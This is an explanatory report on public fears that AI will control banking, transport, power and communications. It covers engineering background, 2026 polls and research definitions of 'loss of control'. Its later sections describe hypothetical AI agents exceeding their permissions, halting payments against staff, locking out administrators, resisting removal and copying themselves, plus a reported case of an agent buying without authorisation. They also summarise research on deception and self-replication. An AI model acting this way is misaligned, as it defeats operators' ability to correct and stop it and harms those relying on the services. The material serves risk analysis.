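# Public fears of AI control over banking, transport and communications, and their engineering basis

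## How automated infrastructure works and where AI enters it

Public fears about artificial intelligence (AI) often concern critical infrastructure, meaning the payment, transport, communications, electricity and water systems whose failure would quickly harm many people. People worry that AI will take over these systems and that nobody will be able to step in. This worry combines four claims. An AI system might seize control against its operators' wishes, ordinary automation might fail before people can intervene, people might use AI to attack infrastructure, and societies might come to depend on AI so heavily that they cannot go back. Each claim rests on assumptions about how the infrastructure works now, how much of it is AI, and what happens when someone switches it off.

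Automation is much older than AI. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Thermostats and autopilots meet that definition without having to learn anything.

### The control loop

Most automated infrastructure consists of control loops. A sensor measures a physical quantity. A controller compares the measurement with a target (the set point) and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a switch or a motor. The actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures again. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) uses these parts to describe systems as different as pipelines and railways.

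A simple example is the voltage regulator on a rural power line, which adjusts the voltage without forecasting or help from a control room. Suppose it is set to 120 volts on its own measuring scale, with a tolerance of one volt either way. In the early evening, households switch on their cookers and the reading falls to 118.4. The controller waits 30 seconds in case the dip passes. If the reading is still below 119, a motor moves a contact to the next tap on a transformer winding, which adds 0.75 volts. The reading is now 119.15, which is within the tolerance, so the motor does not move again unless the reading leaves that range.

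Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop, because the output feeds back into the input. A traffic light on a fixed timetable is an open loop, because it follows its settings regardless of what is happening on the street. In manual mode, people do all the controlling. A large plant contains many loops, some of which supply the set points for others, and NIST says their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. No person could approve each action in the fastest loops, with or without AI. Operators instead watch readings on a screen, change set points and limits, and take over when something looks wrong. People have controlled power grids this way for decades.

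### Fixed rules, trained models and agents

Voltage regulators, railway interlockings and programmable logic controllers all follow rules that engineers wrote. Interlockings hold a signal at red while another train occupies the track ahead, and programmable logic controllers are small, rugged computers that run pumps and valves. Given the same inputs and the same internal state, a fixed-rule system produces the same output. Testers can therefore list the conditions it may meet and check them, and for a compact system such as an interlocking, engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that no combination of inputs leads to a forbidden result. But if the engineer overlooked a situation, or a sensor sends a false reading, the program will do the wrong thing every time. Most infrastructure automation is rule-based, and much of it is decades old, because operators keep industrial equipment in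 service far longer than office computers.

In a statistical model, an algorithm fits the rule to past examples instead of a person writing it. The examples might be records of which card payments turned out to be fraudulent, or of how a generator vibrated in the month before it failed. A trained model will usually give the same answer to the same input, but there are too many possible inputs to list, so testers measure how often it errs on examples that were not in its training data. The resulting error rate holds only while conditions resemble those in the training data. When a factory changes its process, for example, accuracy can decline without any visible fault, a problem that engineers call drift.

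Even a model with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 comes from a failing machine, and that a model catches 99% of those readings but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Out of 100,000 readings, it raises 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten are false. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told operators to compare a model's false alarms with the frequency of real faults. They warned that such errors distract operators and can cause needless shutdowns.

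AI agents are the newest of these systems and the hardest to predict. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run commands or make payments. Its permissions, meaning what its owner has authorised it to do with those tools, limit the harm it can cause. Many agents run on large language models, which generate text in response to a written request. Engineers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same request can produce different answers. They can reduce the randomness, but a small change of wording may still change the answer, and an early choice by an agent alters every step that follows. Testers can count an agent's failures across many scenarios, but they cannot try every sequence of actions open to it.

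Language models also fabricate plausible but false information. For these reasons, CISA and its partners wrote in December 2025 that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" around physical equipment. Models have become considerably more capable since, but a safety engineer also needs evidence about rare failures, which a good average score does not provide. One practical compromise is to put a conventional fixed-rule program between the agent and the equipment, which guarantees that no command outside set bounds gets through.

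The word "AI" causes some confusion here. CISA and its partners used a definition from US law that covers statistical modelling and even the rule-based programs inside industrial controllers. The electricity grid has run on AI for many years by that definition, but very little of the equipment uses AI in the everyday sense, which is closer to "something like ChatGPT".

### Office computing and operational technology

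Operational technology consists of the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as signals, valves and breakers. Office computing handles documents, accounts and messages, and a fault there can lose data or delay work. A fault in operational technology can flood a street or damage a turbine that takes months to replace, so operators are more cautious with these systems. NIST advises them to test security updates under field conditions before installing them, to keep the two networks apart, and to give staff separate accounts for each. Many industrial controllers also have a physical key switch, which NIST recommends leaving in the "run" position except when an engineer is reprogramming the device. On many models, that position prevents anyone from loading a new program over the network.

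Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide an installation into levels. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, the operators' screens for a single process at level 2, and site-wide systems at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA and its partners, trained predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3 and language models in levels 4 and 5. Some modern local controllers run a small trained model that detects abnormal readings. At levels above the controllers, models are used to detect early signs of wear and estimate when a machine will need maintenance. A language model at the business level may analyse data that the operator has exported from the equipment network.

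The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control system without leaving a permanent connection back in. Where an operator follows that advice, a language model can summarise a turbine's readings but cannot change its speed. The agencies did not measure how many operators follow it, and they noted one trend in the opposite direction. Manufacturers now sell control devices with AI built in, some of which need an internet connection to work.

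Banking does not fit this description well. A payment is a change to a set of records, so most of a bank's critical systems are ordinary office computing. A program with permission to change those records can move money directly, without operating a physical device such as a valve or breaker.

### Advising, deciding and acting

What people have connected AI to matters more than whether a system contains it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Card fraud detection, which the UK government hopes to improve through its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, shows the difference. Software that collects the details of a purchase and scores its risk is advising if a clerk chooses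 what to do. It is deciding if it also chooses to block the card, and acting if it then blocks the card itself. A bank can automate each function to a different degree.

The three researchers used a ten-level scale for the choice of action. The scale corresponds roughly to three everyday terms. A person "in the loop" approves each action, a person "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and when people are "out of the loop," the system acts without them.

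| Level | What the computer does | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Does everything |
| 2–4 | Offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one | In the loop |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it within a set time | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | On the loop, if there is still time to reverse the action |
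| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or when its program selects to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The same model can be used at almost any level of this scale. In NIST's example, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room and alerts a control centre, where staff turn on the spare air conditioning. The sensor is not wired to the cooling unit, so a person is in the loop. An engineer could add that wire in an afternoon and move the system up several levels without changing the sensor.

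A person "on the loop" protects against harm only if they can notice a problem and respond in time, and research on human supervisors gives reasons to doubt that they often can. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. CISA and its partners warned that when AI directly adjusts equipment, a problem can escalate before operators know of it. They advised operators to limit such control unless a human is in the loop, and lawmakers have begun to require human oversight by law.

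### What happens when the automation stops

A fail-safe system is designed so that its likely failures leave it in a harmless state. Railways have used such systems since the nineteenth century. In a track circuit, a weak electric current runs through the rails and holds up a relay, and the signal can be green only while the relay is up. When a train arrives, its wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A dead battery or a cut wire also stops the current and turns the signal red. Air brakes are also fail-safe, because air pressure holds them off and a burst hose applies them. On lines where trains receive permission to move by radio, onboard equipment stops the train if the radio signal is lost for too long.

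This works because a stationary train on a protected stretch of track is in little danger. An aircraft at cruising height has no equivalent safe state, so its designers build in backups, including several flight computers, independent power supplies, and simpler control modes for the pilots if the computers fail. Hospitals also need backup power because equipment such as ventilators must keep running. Batteries supply the most urgent equipment for the seconds it takes to start the diesel generators. Electricity networks fall between these cases. When a protective relay detects a fault and disconnects a power line, the line is safe, but the customers at the end of it lose power.

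Where stopping is dangerous, operators need a fallback, a simpler or manual way to keep the service going. NIST recommends designing systems to step down gradually from full automation to an emergency mode with more human involvement, and then to fully manual operation. CISA and its partners applied this idea to AI, telling operators to set performance thresholds below which a system reverts to conventional automation or to people, and to keep staff practised in manual operation, because skills fade when a machine does the work. Switching off a model that predicts maintenance dates makes operations somewhat less efficient, but software that flies an aircraft can be switched off safely only if a person or another system is ready to take over.

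### Where AI is in use

Few financial firms surveyed by British regulators give AI agents broad autonomy. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gathered answers from 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them completed the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that about 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments or executing trades. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

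The sample is small, and the firms described themselves. The 2% is a share of firms, so comparing it with the regulators' 2024 survey can't show a trend. That survey measured a share of AI uses, and The Stack reported that one in 50 involved fully autonomous decisions. The 46% deserves more attention than it gets, because it means that in nearly half of these firms AI already acts within limits that people set beforehand.

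CISA and its partners described typical uses of AI around physical equipment level by level, but did not count operators or separate sectors. Driverless taxis are an obvious case of AI acting in transport, because trained models steer and brake them on public roads.

| Sector | AI advises | AI decides or acts | Fixed rules still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (UK survey, 2026) | Decision support in 80% of firms | Within preset rules in 46% of firms; with human approval for some actions in 22%; with broad autonomy in 2% | Checking balances and limits, posting payments |
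| Transport (typical uses) | Warnings of equipment faults, maintenance dates | Driving some taxis | Railway signalling, most autopilot functions |
| Communications (typical uses) | Detection of anomalies and intrusions | Some automated defence against intrusions | Routing of traffic, switching to spare links |
| Electricity (typical uses) | Predictions of grid frequency, warnings of equipment faults | Small models in some local controllers, for example to balance loads | Voltage regulation, disconnection of faulty lines |

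## What people fear, and what the polls measure

Americans repeatedly told pollsters in 2026 that AI worried them. But pollsters seldom asked about payments, flights, power supplies or phone networks, so any estimate of how many people fear for these systems has to rely on answers to more general questions.

### The main polls of 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat). The wording "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes. Someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred can reasonably be somewhat concerned, so the result does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

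Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents had to choose one, so the question didn't measure how many people fear both. Many probably do, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

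The poll behind the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), run with the research centre NORC and published in October, was more about pace and government. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots. Either remark would count as "worried about AI" in a poll, but he did not mention that a self-driving truck might fail on the motorway with nobody able to stop it.

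In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults to rate the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, while 22% saw a very small chance or none. Seventeen percent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe people out, and "terrified" describes them better than it describes the majority.

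Headlines about rising fear can also rest on changes small enough to be chance. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September. In the poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 39% said AI was having a negative impact, up from 36% a month earlier. Two polls of this size can easily differ by three points by chance. Longer series of polls are better evidence that worry is growing. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which includes a survey from 22–28 June, shows that concern about AI in daily life has increased over several years and is still climbing among young adults.

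British figures are similar. YouGov polled 1,287 British adults in December 2025 and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third of them ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said that scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety. That phrase could mean a superhuman machine ruling the world, or bank software refusing a loan with no way to appeal. The United States and Canada had the most negative outlook of the 15 countries and Nigeria the most positive, so the American polls that dominate the evidence describe an unusually pessimistic public.

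Even in America, more voters worry about inflation and healthcare than about AI. In March, Fox News (2026) found that 86% were extremely or very concerned about inflation, 81% about healthcare and 66% about AI. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 79% of voters were confident that they control technology, while 20% thought that technology controls them.

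### Few polls name infrastructure

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how Americans expect AI to affect 13 areas of life, from medical research to children's safety online. Power supply, transport and payments are not on the list. The closest item is household utility costs, on which 38% expected a negative effect and 14% a positive one. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, which 69% expected AI to make worse.

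RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) reported that 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their top concern, 24% the risk of electricity blackouts, and 21% job losses. Since so many respondents chose electricity costs, the blackout answer probably reflects concern about how much power data centres use. It is weak evidence that people fear AI operating the grid.

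Pollsters have studied vehicles more closely. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that in a 2025 survey by the motoring association AAA, six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on an annual survey and covers licensed drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation. Their most common concern was malfunction, at every level of automation from driver assistance to full self-driving. Between 2019 and 2025, they became more comfortable with fully automated subways and trains but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars.

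That contrast makes engineering sense, whether or not the drivers had this in mind, because a robotaxi shares the road with pedestrians and other drivers, unlike a train on protected track. The AAA results also suggest that people who think about a particular machine worry about it breaking down, a more practical fear than the ones in the general polls.

The best evidence on money is a survey of 2,500 adults that CBS News and YouGov carried out on 16–19 March. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) reports that most were uncomfortable with AI handling their finances or driving their taxis, though they were happy for it to proofread or search online. However, someone could object to AI handling their finances without having any view on whether it should run a payment network.

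Morning Consult came closest to asking about an automated failure that nobody can stop, but its question was about war. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults that the firm conducted on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Of those polled, 54% were very concerned about AI making errors in high-stakes military situations "with no human to intervene". Between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the other five scenarios, which included misinformation and mass surveillance. These results are so close that respondents may have been expressing general unease about AI rather than judging each danger separately.

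None of these pollsters asked about air traffic control, phone networks or card payments. Quinnipiac did not ask about power grids or banks either, so its 73% does not measure opinion on them. People sometimes suspect AI when one of these systems fails, as some did when US flights were grounded in November 2026.

### How wording changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10–11 June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of those surveyed, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed.

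Respondents had to agree or disagree with a single statement, and some people will agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. The statement also mentioned no cost or mechanism, and whether an off switch can work is a separate question. Another item combined two opinions, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. Although 84% agreed, respondents who held only one of these opinions had no way to say so.

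People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. But only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways that humans shouldn't. Acquiescence may therefore have added some points to the 86%, but it is unlikely to have produced a majority that large.

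Forced-choice questions make habitual agreement harder because they set one policy against another. When the AI Policy Institute used them, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Most voters still favour oversight in this format, but the size of the majority varies, and support for bans varies more. In the institute's polling, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them without AI rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safety rules.

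Support for halting AI development varies even more between polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025), another advocacy group, found just under two-thirds of US adults in favour of an immediate pause. A year later, Quinnipiac found far less support for stopping development.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until there is proof of safety | Just under two-thirds |
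| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | Whether AI is now advanced enough to justify a pause | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% |

These polls differ in date and sample as well as wording, so the cleanest comparison is between the two AI Policy Institute results, which come from the same survey. Changing the alternative offered to a ban shifted support for the ban by 42 points. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose to slow development down, and some of them might well have backed a pause if the only other answer had been no.

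Polls also differ on which age groups are more worried. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. The Associated Press reported the opposite, with people under 30 more concerned than people over 60. Annenberg likewise found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The polls did not ask identical questions, but differences in sampling may also contribute. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people choose to join, whereas Annenberg used a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random and which generally represents the whole population better.

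Democrats and Republicans largely agree that dangerous AI should have an off switch, but they differ on how dangerous AI is. The AI Policy Institute found 88% agreement on the off switch among Democrats and 83% among Republicans, and it called partisan differences "negligible". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious.

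A poll's sponsor can influence the result without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions, the alternatives and the headline number. To its credit, the AI Policy Institute published the full wording of its questions and reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions. But the front page features the off-switch figure, which is outside that range because it came from a different set of items.

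### Worry and use

Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 US adults from 5 July to 1 August 2026. The survey found that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, and 27% used AI every day. Among the daily users, 48% said they were worried about AI, almost the same share as among all adults. The pattern is similar in Britain, where about half of people use AI every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

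The same Americans were reluctant to let AI make decisions about people. Fewer than one in ten would let it decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI involved at all. More people accepted it as an assistant. In hiring, for example, 34% would let it help if a person made the final choice.

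Using a chatbot is consistent with refusing to let one decide on a mortgage, because a person can ignore advice but may have to accept a rejection. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, the public is fairly comfortable with machines that analyse information but much less comfortable with machines that choose and act. British financial firms appear similarly cautious, since very few give AI agents broad autonomy.

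What people say about AI doesn't always reflect what they know about it. Rutgers researchers asked respondents to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. If a pollster did ask whether AI should control railway signals, many respondents would probably not know what controls the signals now, which limits how well such a poll could measure the actual danger. But people don't need to understand neural networks to want a human to review their loan application.

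### A fear older than computers

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. A professor there had argued that machines were evolving far faster than animals and would eventually dominate humans. Butler was writing soon after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and it isn't clear how seriously he meant the argument. The professor also argued that people could not give up machines entirely, because without any tools, clothing or knowledge of how to make them, humanity would die out within weeks. He wanted to destroy as many machines as people could still do without, before they became even more dependent on them.

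In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. When the music develops a fault and the bathwater starts to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to the problems. By this time nobody understands the whole Machine, and the apparatus that repairs it has broken down. The Machine never rebels, but when it finally stops, the people who depend on it die.

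The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied such worries to real computers in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", an essay in the journal *Science* in 1960. He cited a draughts program that had learned to beat its creator, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, as evidence that a machine could outdo its programmer. Wiener was especially concerned that if a machine acted faster than people could follow, they might discover a mistake only after the damage was done. He concluded that people had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want.

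Samuel replied in the same journal a few months later, arguing that a computer has no will of its own and that its conclusions follow from the program and data people give it. That is a reasonable answer to the idea of a rebellious machine, but it doesn't address Wiener's point about speed. A program without a will can still do great harm if its instructions are wrong and nobody can stop it in time.

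### Four claims

Suppose card payments in a city stop working for a day. An AI system might have blocked them and locked its operators out. A faulty update might have spread through the bank's computers before the staff understood the problem. Criminals might have used AI to find a way in. Or the bank might have switched off an unreliable AI system and then found that its staff could no longer process payments without it.

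A customer at the till would notice no difference between these cases, but the bank would need a different remedy for each. The first calls for tighter permissions, the second for an automatic limit that halts a bad update, the third for better security, and the last for a fallback that staff have practised. Each case illustrates a separate claim about AI and infrastructure, and each claim needs its own evidence.

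| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI seizes control | An AI system takes or keeps control of infrastructure against its operators' wishes | A system exceeds its permissions, and its operators cannot regain control |
| Automation fails and nobody can intervene | A fault causes serious harm before anyone can stop it, with or without AI | People need longer to notice, understand and act than the fault takes to do harm |
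| People use AI to attack | Criminals, governments or others use AI to damage or disrupt infrastructure | Attackers do something with AI that they could not have done, or not as quickly, without it |
| Dependence cannot be reversed | A service can no longer run without AI at an acceptable cost | Operators switch the AI off, and the fallback cannot carry the load |

Public opinion only roughly follows these distinctions. Quinnipiac's question about autonomous agents is closest to the claim that AI seizes control, and its question about human misuse to the claim that people use AI to attack. The drivers who told AAA they feared a malfunction were worried about automation failing. None of these pollsters asked whether people thought a society that relied on AI could still return to working without it.

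A real incident may support more than one claim. If criminals direct an AI agent at one bank and it also breaks into others they never named, people have used AI to attack and the agent has exceeded its instructions. Dependence is harder to spot because it can build up for years while everything works, and operators may discover it only when they try to run the service by hand.

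## What researchers mean by loss of control

Researchers and lawmakers use the phrase "loss of control" for events ranging from an AI agent ignoring an instruction to human extinction. Their definitions differ mainly in how bad the outcome must be and how hard it must be to recover. Other industries use the phrase differently. In aviation, it can simply mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path.

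### Four definitions and a halted payment system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the research, has one of the stricter definitions of loss of control. It requires that one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This includes cases where recovery would be slow and expensive, which the 2025 edition left uncertain by requiring "no clear path to regaining control".

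The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, change or switch off a model. The definition sets no minimum cost or duration. However, the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must stem from the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

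In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, used "loss of control" to mean that human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety lab Apollo Research quote this definition.

The broadest of the four definitions is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate that September. It lists seven conditions, any one of which is enough. They include behaving contrary to instructions, breaking operators' rules and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French.

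Suppose a bank connects an AI agent to its payment system to investigate suspicious transfers, and tells it never to interrupt the service. One morning, the agent mistakes a burst of wage payments for fraud and halts all payments. Staff restart them, and the agent halts them again. After six hours, staff find and revoke the permissions that let the agent halt payments, and the service resumes.

| Definition | Does the six-hour halt count? | Why |
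|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Staff regained control the same day at modest cost |
| EU Code of Practice | Literally yes, but probably not as a systemic risk | Staff could not reliably direct the agent, but one bank's outage would hardly affect the whole EU market |
| RAND, 2025 | Doubtful | Oversight failed, but the consequences were far from catastrophic |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes | The agent disobeyed an instruction |

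Small changes to the story could change which definitions apply. If the agent had halted payments across a continent, the EU and RAND definitions might well apply. If it had copied itself onto so many machines that the bank had to rebuild its systems from scratch, the International AI Safety Report's definition might apply too. If the bank had told the agent to halt payments whenever it suspected fraud, even the Hawley-Blumenthal definition might not fit, because the agent would have been following its instructions. The bill would still cover the outage under a separate heading, threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure.

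These differences could soon have legal consequences. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a newer bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, alongside unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Deviation, bounded and strict

Stix and colleagues dealt with the disagreement by sorting events into degrees, based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Interrupting the harm may involve stopping both the AI system and whatever it has set off. A blackout, for instance, can keep spreading after engineers disconnect the software that started it.

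A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to contain. One example the Apollo researchers give is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought a product after its user asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The researchers reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees.

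To see what other researchers had in mind, they read 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that explained in detail how AI could cause harm and fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to put a dollar figure on the damage. For half of these they found published estimates of similar events, and for the rest they made rough calculations. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involved a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

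The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, so the researchers converted them to a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The researchers drew the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion in damage, which gives a score of about 62 (100 × 9.15 ÷ 14.74). They based it on a 2011 US government risk assessment that treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that sum for inflation. Eight scenarios fell between this line and existential catastrophe, and the four extinction scenarios were at the top of the scale.

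A serious weakness of the method is that the researchers used the same dollar figure for both axes, because the scenarios contained little information about persistence. All 12 points therefore lie on one diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, as many infrastructure failures are. Extinction may also be over-represented because, as they acknowledge, its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They inferred that researchers who write about loss of control do not mean small incidents, because no scenarios fell below the line. This is weak evidence, since few people would write a detailed scenario about a small incident.

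The three degrees are still useful as rough labels. Here are four infrastructure scenarios. The costs in the payment and power examples are assumed for illustration.

| Scenario | Severity | Persistence | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's agent halts payments for six hours | $20 million (score 50) | Low, because staff can revoke its permissions | Deviation |
| An agent wrongly cuts power to a large region for two days | $6 billion (score 66) | Low for the agent, which engineers disconnect in minutes, but higher for the blackout | Bounded by cost, though the agent itself is easy to stop |
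| An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl (a RAND scenario) | High | High, because the AI resists removal and recovery is slow | Bounded |
| AI systems hold power and communications networks worldwide, and humanity dies out | Total (score 100) | Permanent | Strict |

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control and separates cases where recovery is impossible from those where it is extremely costly. An operator also needs to know what caused the problem, and the paper divides the recoverable cases into adversarial and accidental ones.

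In adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. The adversary is the AI, not a criminal who uses it. In accidental loss of control, people lose control without any system trying to escape. They may have become too dependent on AI to switch it off, or many agents may interact faster than anyone can supervise. Agents competing for a resource such as energy or cash could also use it up before people react.

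An accidental failure should end once someone breaks the connection that sustains it, but an adversarial system can adapt to responders' actions and might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental cases and planned escalation for adversarial ones. The bank in the example might not know at first which kind it faced, since an agent that keeps halting payments could be misidentifying fraud or working to keep staff out.

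Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could be triggered by misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers, operators or users, or by a malfunction without misalignment. For example, an agent might share its operator's aim exactly and still mistake a live control system for a test copy. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not remove the risk from malfunctions. Stix and colleagues describe a future "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability and access for either kind of trigger to cause a loss of control.

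This argument is theoretical and includes no probabilities. It is most convincing for bounded cases, because a malfunction in a powerful system can do enormous damage before anyone repairs it. It is harder to see how a malfunction alone would become permanent, since a faulty program does not normally work to prevent its own repair.

### What a takeover would need

To take over infrastructure deliberately, an AI would need the ability to undermine human control, an aim that conflicts with what people want, and access to important systems. People would also have to fail to stop it.

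Breaking any link would prevent the takeover, but the links are not independent. A more capable system would probably receive more access and be harder to stop. Multiplying the links' probabilities as if they were independent could therefore make the danger look much smaller than it is. For example, giving each of the four links an even chance would yield 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) declined to combine their findings into one estimate because nobody has a validated model of how the parts fit together.

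Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that a power-seeking AI might need, such as strategic deception and self-replication. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole property and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The evidence on self-replication was contradictory. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which is a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real deployments.

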